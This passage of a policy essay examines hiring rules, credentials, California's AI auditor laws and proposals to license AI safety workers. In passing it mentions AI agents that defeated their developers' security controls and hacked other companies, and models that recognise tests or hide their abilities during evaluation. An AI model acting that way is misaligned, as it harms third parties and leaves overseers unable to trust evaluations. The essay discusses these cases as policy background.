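| UK AI Security Institute | Civil service researcher or engineer | No general rule; the institute sets criteria for each post and can accept experience |
| CAISI | Computer scientist, series 1550 | Required, with specified coursework |
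| CAISI | IT specialist, series 2210 | Replaceable by experience |
| EU AI Office | Contract agent in the highest group | Required, normally at least three years of university; equivalent training in limited cases |

The British institute has the most freedom in hiring. It has generally looked for people with research or engineering experience, whether from a university, a company or open-source projects, and has tested them with technical exercises as well as interviews. Our evaluator would have a reasonable chance there. At the EU AI Office, she would have to persuade officials that her four years of work amounted to professional training at university level, and that hiring her on that basis was in the interest of the service. These bodies do similar work and want similar people, so the work can't explain why their rules differ so much.

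Citizenship rules may exclude more good candidates than degree requirements do. Most American federal jobs are open only to US citizens, and the EU normally hires citizens of its member states. Britain accepts its own citizens and those of Ireland and many Commonwealth countries, among others, but some posts need a security clearance that is hard for recent arrivals to get. MATS, by contrast, takes people of any nationality and will pay for a US visa. When safety testing moves from nonprofits into government, a well-qualified Brazilian may lose access to the work because of her nationality.

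Universities are stricter than agencies about permanent posts and looser about temporary ones. A professor with a grant can hire our evaluator as a research engineer for two years based on her code. To become a professor, she would nearly always need a doctorate, papers in respected journals or conferences, and letters from established academics. A committee of professors would judge her papers, so members of the occupation control entry, as in medicine, but without a law requiring it. Forum posts and confidential reports for AI companies would count for little, even if they had changed how those companies built their models. Universities also award the degrees that agencies ask for. As universities hire more AI safety researchers, they will probably offer more courses in the subject, and those courses may eventually become requirements for government jobs.

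### Why organizations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field so often become alike. Their paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that this can happen without making the organizations any better at their work, because similarity brings them legitimacy. It called this process isomorphism and described several pressures that produce it.

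An organization faces coercive pressure from governments and from other organizations it depends on. CAISI uses OPM's job series because it belongs to the federal government, whether or not the series suit AI evaluation. A nonprofit that wants a government contract may have to list its staff's qualifications in the form the agency prefers, which would give it a reason to hire people whose qualifications fit.

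Under mimetic pressure, an organization that doesn't know what works copies one that seems successful. When MATS needed to sort a growing number of applicants, it used résumé reviews and a commercial coding test, which Kidd describes as standard at technology companies. If the test worked poorly, MATS could not be criticized for choosing an unusual method.

Normative pressure comes from professionals themselves. People who took the same courses and belong to the same networks tend to agree on what a good candidate looks like and to hire others who agree. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organizations would grow more alike the more they relied on academic credentials to choose their staff. Fellowships could have the same effect in AI safety. A former fellow who now runs a team knows what completing the MATS fellowship involves, and may find it harder to judge a candidate's fifteen years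 of work in hospital safety.

The theory explains CAISI better than it explains MATS. MATS received 2,203 applications, so it would have needed some quick filter even if no technology company had ever used one. Growth alone can make hiring much more formal. The British institute also fits the theory poorly, because it belongs to a large bureaucracy but still hires people based on what they have built.

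How an organization responds to learning that a filter doesn't work can help separate the two explanations. An organization that adopted the filter to save time should replace it with another quick one, while an organization that wanted to look respectable will be tempted to keep it. The unsigned analysis recommends that MATS drop its coding test or give it less weight, and MATS had already moved in that direction in its summer 2026 selection. CAISI couldn't drop the calculus requirement, because OPM wrote it for every computer scientist in the government. Coercive pressure can therefore keep a requirement in place long after the people doing the hiring have stopped believing in it.

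Similar organizations may also make similar mistakes. If every institute hires computer science graduates, they may all be good at measuring whether a model can break into a network but slow to notice how it treats families in a child welfare case. A requirement that only one institute sets does less damage, and may even help, because the people it excludes can work at another.

### Do the requirements predict good work?

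No published study appears to have measured whether a degree, a fellowship or a place in a particular job series predicts performance in AI safety work. Research on hiring methods in other jobs gives employers some guidance, but agencies that require a master's degree for evaluators and nonprofits that ignore degrees are both still guessing.

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, tested how well fellows' applications predicted their mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The features included education, a coding test, counts of relevant experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together they accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34% among 67 in the eighth and 26% among 55 in the ninth. No feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

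Even these results overstate how much the applications predicted, because a model with many features and few people will fit the data partly by luck. The model for the seventh cohort seems to have had five features, and five columns of random numbers would account for about 9% of the variation among 57 people on average. The applications in that cohort may therefore have predicted nothing. For the later cohorts, nine random features would account for about 14% and 17%, which leaves only a little real signal.

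According to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the coding test predicted fairly well who got in. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the fellows, however, the correlation between scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11 in the seventh cohort, −0.18 in the eighth and 0.02 in the ninth. The analysis concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't help fellows do good research.

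That may be right, but selection alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 400 applicants, and good coders make up half of those with a good research record and half of those without one. A good research record adds two points to a mentor's rating, and good coding adds one. The program takes everyone with at least one of these strengths.

| Applicants | Number | Eventual rating | Admitted? |
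|---|---|---|---|
| Good coder, good record | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| Good coder, weak record | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Weak coder, good record | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Weak coder, weak record | 100 | 0 | No |

Good coding skills add a point to anyone's rating, but the good and weak coders among the fellows both average 2 because the program admitted weak coders only if they had a strong research record. Anyone who looked only at fellows would wrongly conclude that coding made no difference. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, so it can't tell from them whether the coding test is useless or has already screened out applicants who would have done poorly.

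The type of reference a fellow had also did little to predict mentors' evaluations. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared 32 fellows in the ninth cohort who had a reference from an AI safety organization with 54 who did not. Mentors rated the first group 7.65 out of 10 on average and the second 7.31, and having such a reference did not improve the model's predictions once it included the reviewers' scores. Fellows with a reference from an academic in machine learning did slightly worse than the rest. With so few people, either difference could easily be due to chance.

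Mentors' ratings also may not measure the right thing. Mentors scored fellows on skill in their subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the differences between scores. A mentor who likes a fellow apparently rates her higher on everything. Commitment to the mission could also partly reflect how far a fellow shares the mentor's views. Publications are a more independent measure, and MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that in the two latest cohorts, reviewers' scores for an applicant's earlier publications were the strongest predictor of later ones. That finding is useful for filling a research job, but less so for hiring our evaluator, whose best work may be a confidential report that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

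A better test wouldn't cost much. MATS could randomly choose 50 of the 1,187 people whose applications scored too low to reach the mentors in 2026, pay them to do the same ten-hour research task as 50 applicants who did reach the mentors, and have researchers grade the results without seeing names. An agency could run a similar test on applicants who lacked the required degree, using a finished evaluation with planted errors. If the rejected group did nearly as well, the filter would be turning away people who could do the work. If it did much worse, the institute would finally have some evidence for its rule.

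## Who may audit an AI system?

If no agency will hire our self-taught evaluator, she can still start a firm and sell her services to AI companies. From January 1, 2029, she will have to register with California before selling some of those services there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this requirement, AB 1405, into law on September 9, 2026, along with SB 813, which creates a voluntary designation for auditors with expertise in AI risk. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires an exam or a degree, and neither stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

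### Which audits need a registered auditor?

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits," which the enacted text defines as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The definition covers AI in general, and most of the systems it includes will probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. For example, a firm that checks whether an employer's hiring software complies with California's discrimination law could be doing a covered audit.

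Much of our evaluator's work may fall outside the definition. If a developer hires her to find out whether its model can break into a hospital's network, she is measuring what the model can do, and no state law limits that ability. But SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to hacking tests before each release, and hires her to check that it ran them properly, she would be assessing a process that the developer needs in order to comply with state law. She would probably have to register for the second job but not the first, even if she ran some of the same tests in both.

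A 2025 draft of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state statute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The final definition also covers audits that companies buy voluntarily, as long as they check compliance with state law. This greatly widened the law's reach, because few California laws require an audit of an AI system. One that does is SB 1119, also from September 2026, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Some of AB 1405's rules may not apply even to those audits, because it exempts any audit required by another law that becomes operative first.

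California's law defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. This definition seems to exclude employees who check their own company's systems, although the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. If employees are exempt, the law repeats the industrial exemption in engineering.

### What registration requires

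To register, an auditor gives California's Government Operations Agency her business name and contact details, the state laws under which she audits, any relevant certifications, and a description of her services of up to 500 words. She also submits her standard operating procedure, which must list the standards she applies and explain the basis for any claim that her methods are accurate, reliable or valid. She may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes the information with her registration number. It can't charge more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

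An applicant who holds no certificates can list none. AB 1405 gives the agency no explicit ground for refusing an applicant who supplies the information and pays. It is therefore a registration law in the usual sense, except that registration is compulsory. The agency must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. Some customers will miss this and mistake registration for state approval, because registered auditors must display their state number on all advertising for covered audits.

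The law requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people assigned to an audit collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it, including any specialized expertise. A firm could send our evaluator to examine the hacking tests and a lawyer to examine the legal duties, and neither would need the other's training. This suits the work better than requiring everyone to hold a master's degree in computer science.

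The audit firm decides whether its own team is good enough. If someone reports a violation, the agency can investigate, refer the case to the Attorney General, or remove the firm from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But an incompetent audit will lead to a complaint only if somebody notices it, and the auditor gives her report to the company she audited, which has little reason to complain if she finds no problems.

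The rules for the report's contents are stricter. The report must cover the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, possible fixes for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The auditor must also describe any material gaps in her access or evidence. If a developer wouldn't let our evaluator test its model with the safeguards switched off, and that mattered to the audit, she would have to say so in the report. She must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, but AB 1405 doesn't require her or the developer to publish the report or send it to the state.

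Registration excludes very few competent people, but it is very weak evidence of competence. Its main benefit may be the public list of auditors and their methods, which would let customers compare firms and researchers study them later.

The requirements for registered auditors could also become stricter without a new law, because auditors must comply with any further professional standards on competence or independence that the agency adopts. The agency might use this power to require training or a practical test, though an auditor who failed the test could argue that the legislature had not meant to allow one.

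### Accountants keep their own rules

Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant or accounting firm would have to register like any other auditor, but the bill would treat it as meeting the independence and competence rules if it follows the accounting profession's own standards. These are the California Accountancy Act, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern how accountants report on other people's claims. Following these standards would also satisfy the rules on what an audit report contains, provided the report addresses the required subjects.

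In this way, accountants can also satisfy any standards the agency adopts later. Suppose the agency required every audit team to include someone who had passed a practical test in AI evaluation. Our evaluator's firm would have to comply, but an accounting firm that followed the AICPA's standards apparently would not. The AICPA does require members to be competent for the work they accept, but accountants would decide what competence in AI auditing means for their own profession.

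They would also judge complaints. If the agency determines that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings to the agency. The text doesn't make clear whether the agency could remove the accountant from the registry during the investigation, or how it would reach its own determination before notifying the board.

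Accountants have therefore gained access to a new kind of work without accepting a new supervisor. In Abbott's terms, this is a generous settlement of jurisdiction, although it doesn't exclude anybody else. The definition of a covered audit also favors accountants, because it uses "internal controls", a standard term in financial auditing, and so makes AI auditing sound close to what they already do.

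There is a reasonable case for treating accountants differently from other AI auditors. An accountant who signs a dishonest AI audit could lose the license she needs for the rest of her practice, while another auditor would lose only the right to do covered audits. Accountants also have long-established rules about evidence, documentation and clients who withhold information, which many AI evaluators have never studied. If the main danger is dishonest or careless paperwork, an accountant may well be the safer choice.

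But an accountant could confirm that a developer ran 300 safety tests, kept the records and obtained every approval, and still not realize that the model had recognized the tests and behaved better during them. To find that out, an accounting firm would have to hire someone like our evaluator. She would do the technical work, much as technologists now run AI tools inside English accounting firms, and an accountant would sign the report.

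The two sets of independence rules may also lead to different results in some cases. AB 1405 flatly forbids auditors to evaluate a system they helped design or operate. The AICPA's code often calls for accountants to weigh a threat to their independence and reduce it with safeguards, though it forbids some arrangements outright. Large accounting firms sell advice on AI as well as audits, so this difference is likely to affect them often.

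### Who supported the laws, and what they had to gain

BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, supported AB 1405 in 2025. Its founder, Shea Brown, testified for the bill and also represented the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Registration costs an established audit firm little and makes its business look more respectable. Supporting it fits Larson's idea of an early step in a professional project, though an ambitious project would have included an entry exam. The draft that BABL AI supported also restricted auditors' later employment, so not every provision benefited the firm.

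Business groups opposed the bill. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She expected a registry without clear standards to encourage questionable audits. The chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, but ACM, which had no such interest, made a similar argument when it refused to help Texas license programmers. The enacted text partly allows for this lack of standards, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only where appropriate ones exist.

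The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the alliance objected to California setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Companies that sell software in many states have good reason to dislike rules that differ by state.

OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Its support committed it to very little, because neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. OpenAI may also have wanted credible outsiders to vouch for it after all the trouble its agents had caused that summer. In November the state's Attorney General sued the company over cyberattacks its agents had carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

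### SB 813 and the experts on risk

SB 813 is closer to AI safety than AB 1405 is. Its enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their planned benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider, among other things, whether they have staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and can stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance when an IVO has misrepresented its work or failed to keep its computers secure.

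The agency must consult working groups on the standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers will be the IVOs' customers. Friedman worried that practitioners would write the rules for their own trade. Here their customers would also help write the rules, and those customers may prefer a standard that is easy to pass.

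An auditor can keep working without the designation, so it resembles certification, except that it applies to organizations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. It is also voluntary for developers, since the bill expressly does not require them to hire an IVO. A developer might still hire one because of the risk of a lawsuit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the agency's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

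The original bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private organizations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. That presumption could save a company facing a large claim a lot of money, so developers would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier.

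A later draft would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced ones would have reflected emerging best practice. The final version dropped the presumption and the commission, and gave the work to an existing agency.

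Nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to recent cases in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
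| Ban on unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

The summary on Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 for the registry, but the order sets December 1. The order doesn't mention the ban, and a governor can't use an executive order to change a date in a statute. If the agency meets its deadline, auditors will have 13 months when registration is optional.

### From designation to a license

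The order also asked the agency to recommend stronger laws by November 16. The agency was to consider, among other options, placing IVOs in large developers' laboratories and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks. According to CalMatters, the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further than the two laws by recommending that the state license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lack sufficient independence or technical expertise.

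UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to give the IVOs enough access to do this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing would cover every stage of a model's training, development and deployment.

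| | Registered AI auditor | Designated IVO | Licensed IVO (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Audits of compliance with state law | Assessments of AI risk | Continuous testing of advanced models |
| Does the auditor need the status? | Yes, from 2029 | No | Yes |
| Must developers hire one? | Not under AB 1405 | No | Yes, if they build the most advanced models |
| Does the state check expertise first? | No | Yes | Yes |
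| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | Possibly the state |

The proposal would create the official check that software licensing lacked. Large developers would need assessments from a licensed organization, so auditors would have to get the license.

The license would belong to the organization, so our evaluator could work for a licensed organization without a degree, at least at first. Her prospects would depend on how the state judged "technical expertise." An agency that might have to defend its refusals in court could count the doctorates on an applicant's staff, for the same reason that public employers rely on degrees. Licensed organizations would then have a reason to prefer staff with doctorates, and a degree requirement could develop without a vote.

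The recommendations are not binding, though Newsom has promoted the plan as a blueprint for legislation. He is about to leave office, and legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Four outside experts advised the agency. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, has argued for years that governments should license private organizations to regulate AI, so it is unsurprising that the report favors a similar approach.

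### Why competence doesn't make an auditor independent

The report treats independence and technical expertise as separate grounds for losing a license, and an auditor can indeed have one without the other. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, employed thousands of licensed accountants who had passed demanding exams. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. More exams would have done little to reduce the firm's financial interest in keeping Enron as a client.

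AB 1405 restricts some conflicts of interest. An auditor can't take on an audit if she has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, though reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. A firm can't assign anyone who worked for the company being audited in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. No individual may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

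An auditor may work for a developer after auditing it. Earlier drafts of the law banned this for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text does not, so any account of the law that includes the ban is describing a draft. An evaluator could sign a favorable report on Friday and apply to the developer on Monday, and the hope of a well-paid job could influence her at least as much as the audit fee. But the field has few specialist evaluators, and some of them might have avoided auditing if it had ruled out their most likely next employers for a year.

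SB 813 lets IVOs accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, but IVOs still know that the developer can hire someone else next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR has generally declined payment from developers for its evaluations, so if it feels this pressure too, access to the models is probably a large part of the reason.

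### The trouble with choosing your own auditor

Even honest auditors can produce biased results if the developer chooses among them. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five honest auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the state assigns one at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. But if the developer can sound out all five before hiring one, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would pass the model (1 − 0.8⁵).

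Better auditors would only partly solve this problem. If a strict exam halved the error rate from 20% to 10%, the developer would still have a 41% chance of finding a lenient auditor, about twice the risk of assigning one of the original auditors at random. These figures assume that auditors make mistakes independently. Real auditors use similar methods and would often miss the same things, so shopping around would be less useful to a developer. But AB 1405 does not prevent it, and a developer can keep unfavorable opinions to itself.

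Bond ratings had much the same problem. Investors used to pay for them, but from about 1970 the companies and banks that issued the bonds began paying instead. By the 2000s, a bank that had packaged mortgages into securities could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire those that gave the most favorable ones. Agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that later collapsed. This was partly due to incompetence, since the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Letting banks choose among agencies made it worse, because the agencies with the most optimistic models won the business.

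In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each structured finance security. The final law replaced the board with a study, and regulators never set up the system. California's report similarly recommends that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by vendors they have selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding.

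The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

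The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Repeating the measurements may have mattered most, and that is harder to do with AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a practice network resembles a hospital's. Still, the auditors in Gujarat became more accurate without new qualifications.

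### What accounting changed after Enron

Supporters of AB 1405 often compared it to financial auditing, as Bauer-Kahan's office did in a bill analysis from the California Legislature. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, Bauer-Kahan said industry couldn't be left to "simply grade its own homework." Under the current laws, an AI company may still choose and pay its own auditor and keep the results private.

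Financial auditing also allowed too many conflicts of interest before 2002. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors and created a board to inspect audit firms' work. Companies still pay their auditors, so the basic conflict remains, but executives have less control over the auditor.

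AB 1405 has a weaker version of the consulting rule, since it only stops auditors from evaluating their own work. It has no equivalent of the committee of independent directors or the routine inspections. Inspection might be the most useful of these for AI, because an inspector who reruns a sample of an auditor's tests would check both the auditor's competence and honesty.

AI auditors might not worry much about losing their licenses. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, and American officials have since had to consider what would happen to thousands of companies if another one failed. Very few organizations can test the most advanced AI models. If two of them held licenses and the state revoked one, the other would have to take on all the work or developers would have to stop releasing models. Officials who expected this would probably tolerate a lot of poor work before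 revoking a license. A low barrier to entry would therefore make licensing easier to enforce, because other auditors could take over the work of one that lost its license.

Officials who choose the auditors need to be independent too. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A state official under similar pressure could send a lenient auditor to a politically friendly company and a harsh one to its rival. Choosing the auditor at random would prevent that, though officials would still decide who was in the pool.

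## Should AI safety workers be certified or licensed?

California's new laws regulate the firms that audit AI systems, but not the engineers who build them. Some scholars think the law should regulate those engineers first, since they make the choices that an auditor can only inspect later.

### The case for a license

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has made the fullest argument for licensing. She outlined the idea in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in a 2025 law review article. Her opening example is the 2020 rush to build AI tools to help hospitals with COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and released some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and judged none of them ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

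Sharma blames engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. An exam might deal with the ignorance, but engineers also need an enforceable duty to help them resist pressure from employers. She proposes a federal board that would license anyone who builds commercial AI products. The board would write technical and ethical standards, hear complaints, and fine engineers or take away their licenses. People harmed by an AI system could also sue its engineers for malpractice.

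In those lawsuits, the court would compare the engineer's conduct with what competent engineers customarily do, rather than let jurors decide what was reasonable. This protects a careful engineer whose system fails anyway. But it could also protect engineers when the whole industry is careless, because skipping a test is customary if every developer does it. Sharma relies on the board's written standards to prevent that.

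Critics reply that AI has no settled standards. The Association for Computing Machinery refused to help license programmers in 1999 for roughly the same reason. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a rule against the worst practices is useful even when experts disagree about the best ones. The midwife laws support her, since even the least strict ones seem to have saved lives. Her answer is convincing for the COVID-19 tools, because statisticians already knew that developers shouldn't test a model on the data they used to train it. It is less convincing for a model that might be hiding its abilities, because there is no reliable method for a board to require.

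Her proposal also fits AI safety imperfectly. She would exempt academic research and open-source work because they don't sell products to the public. But a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as AI agents did when they attacked real websites during tests in 2026. She also leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering, so our self-taught evaluator may need a license.

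An earlier proposal would require far fewer licenses. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) suggested a new profession of AI Architects, regulated by statute. An architect would have to sign off on certain AI systems at several stages of development and deployment, and again after any substantial change. The architect would also explain the system's decisions to the people affected, because a company might prefer a convenient explanation to a true one. Programmers and evaluators who didn't sign off on anything could work without a license, as most engineers who work on a bridge do.

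NiFhaolain and colleagues looked at Ireland's 229 regulated professions to show that AI resembles work that governments already regulate. The 69 that must carry insurance against professional mistakes all involve risks to people's health, safety or rights, and AI can affect all three. The count is evidence of what governments regulate, but not of whether the regulation did any good.

### Could a licensed employee say no?

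Suppose our evaluator now works for an AI developer and holds a license. The profession's standards call for six weeks of tests before a major release, but her manager wants her approval in two days. If she objected without a license, the company could replace her with someone more agreeable. As a licensed evaluator, she can answer that approving the release would be malpractice and could end her career. Sharma compares this to a hospital that wants its doctors to see twice as many patients. The doctors can refuse if the extra work would force them to give bad care, and the hospital would share the liability if they complied.

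NiFhaolain and colleagues state that an architect's professional duties would override her employer's instructions, as they do for an in-house lawyer, and that firing her for following those duties could count as wrongful dismissal.

American courts have protected employees less than this suggests. Most US employees have no general protection against dismissal, though many states let them sue if they are fired for a reason that violates public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor objected to working on a drug that contained a lot of saccharin. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes support such a lawsuit, but it ruled against her, partly because the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid the research. The oath to do no harm that Sharma wants AI engineers to swear could fail for the same reason.

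In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), an accountant said her employer had fired her for objecting to misleading accounts. Colorado's highest court let her sue because the state accountancy board had specific rules on the subject. But in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let a company lawyer sue after he lost his job for trying to stop the sale of faulty kidney dialysis equipment, partly because his profession's rules already required him to act. A license could therefore oblige an AI safety evaluator to refuse improper requests but leave her with no legal remedy if she is fired for refusing.

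So the protection would need legislation. The duty would have to be specific, such as completing a list of tests before a release, and the law would have to protect people who refuse to sign as well as those who report a danger. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but refusing to sign is different from reporting. California's general labor law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking a statute or regulation, so a board rule with legal force might be enough in California.

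The law would also have to require a licensed engineer's signature, or the manager could release the model without it. Even then, if one engineer refused, the company could ask another. If it employs 20 licensed people and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will sign. A rule that every refusal be recorded where the next signer and the regulator can read it would make it harder to find someone willing. Lawsuits over being fired for refusing are also slow. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her status or leave the United States, so she may well sign even if she would eventually win in court.

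### Who gets the blame?

A personal duty can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies and business models behind them. If an evaluator gives in to a deadline and signs off on a model after two days, and the model then helps someone shut down a hospital, her signature is the easiest evidence to find. The board can take away her license within months, but the deadline may have come from a dozen meetings and is harder to trace to any one person.

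Something like this happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators criticized the company's safety culture, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

NiFhaolain and colleagues say that personal responsibility would add to the company's responsibility, not replace it. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give employers a reason not to push engineers into bad decisions. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on a law that makes the company pay as well. Sharma also wants the person who gives final approval to be responsible for the whole system. Her precedent is the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people.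 The civil engineers' society held the engineer whose seal approved the design responsible for all of it. A structural engineer can at least check the calculations, but Mittelstadt points out that often no single person fully understands an AI system, and that its harms rarely trace back to one decision.

A study of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics found that it had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research across occupations found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behavior unless the organization also enforced it and made it part of its culture. Computing's professional societies can do little more than expel a member, who can then keep working.

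Mittelstadt also recommends licenses, starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He thinks personal duties will fail if nobody regulates the employer.

### What people in the business think

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews about certification with 15 people who work in AI assurance, which uses audits, tests and other methods to check whether an AI system and its developer are trustworthy. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, people who write technical standards, and people who sell training or certificates. Two research and advocacy groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, conducted the study jointly, with interviews held between November 2024 and February 2025.

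Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organization. In their acknowledgments, Groves and colleagues thank the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which both certify auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which sells a certificate in AI governance. Support for certificates from people who sell them is weak evidence that certificates work. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees had mixed incentives.

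The doubts are more informative, particularly from people with a commercial stake in certification. One such interviewee said that some certificates only look nice while others show real ability, and that it's hard to tell which is which. Another said that many experienced people "don't need another certification." If they don't get certified, mostly newcomers will hold the certificate, and employers may start to see it as a sign of inexperience. That would reverse the cost difference that Spence's signals depend on, because 60 hours of study for an exam means more lost income for an evaluator whom clients are already competing to hire.

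Interviewees agreed that assurance takes technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk, and that hardly anyone is expert in all three. They preferred teams of specialists. This counts against a single license, which would either require every specialist to qualify in all three areas or allow some to approve work outside their expertise, such as a lawyer approving a hacking test.

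The methods also change quickly. One interviewee estimated that evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, was "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, a certificate earned just before agents arrived would not have covered most of the work of evaluating them.

Several interviewees worried that a certificate would reward paperwork. They complained that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, often requires organizations to show that a process exists but not that it's any good. An auditor called the standard "not really useful" because a company could comply by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount.

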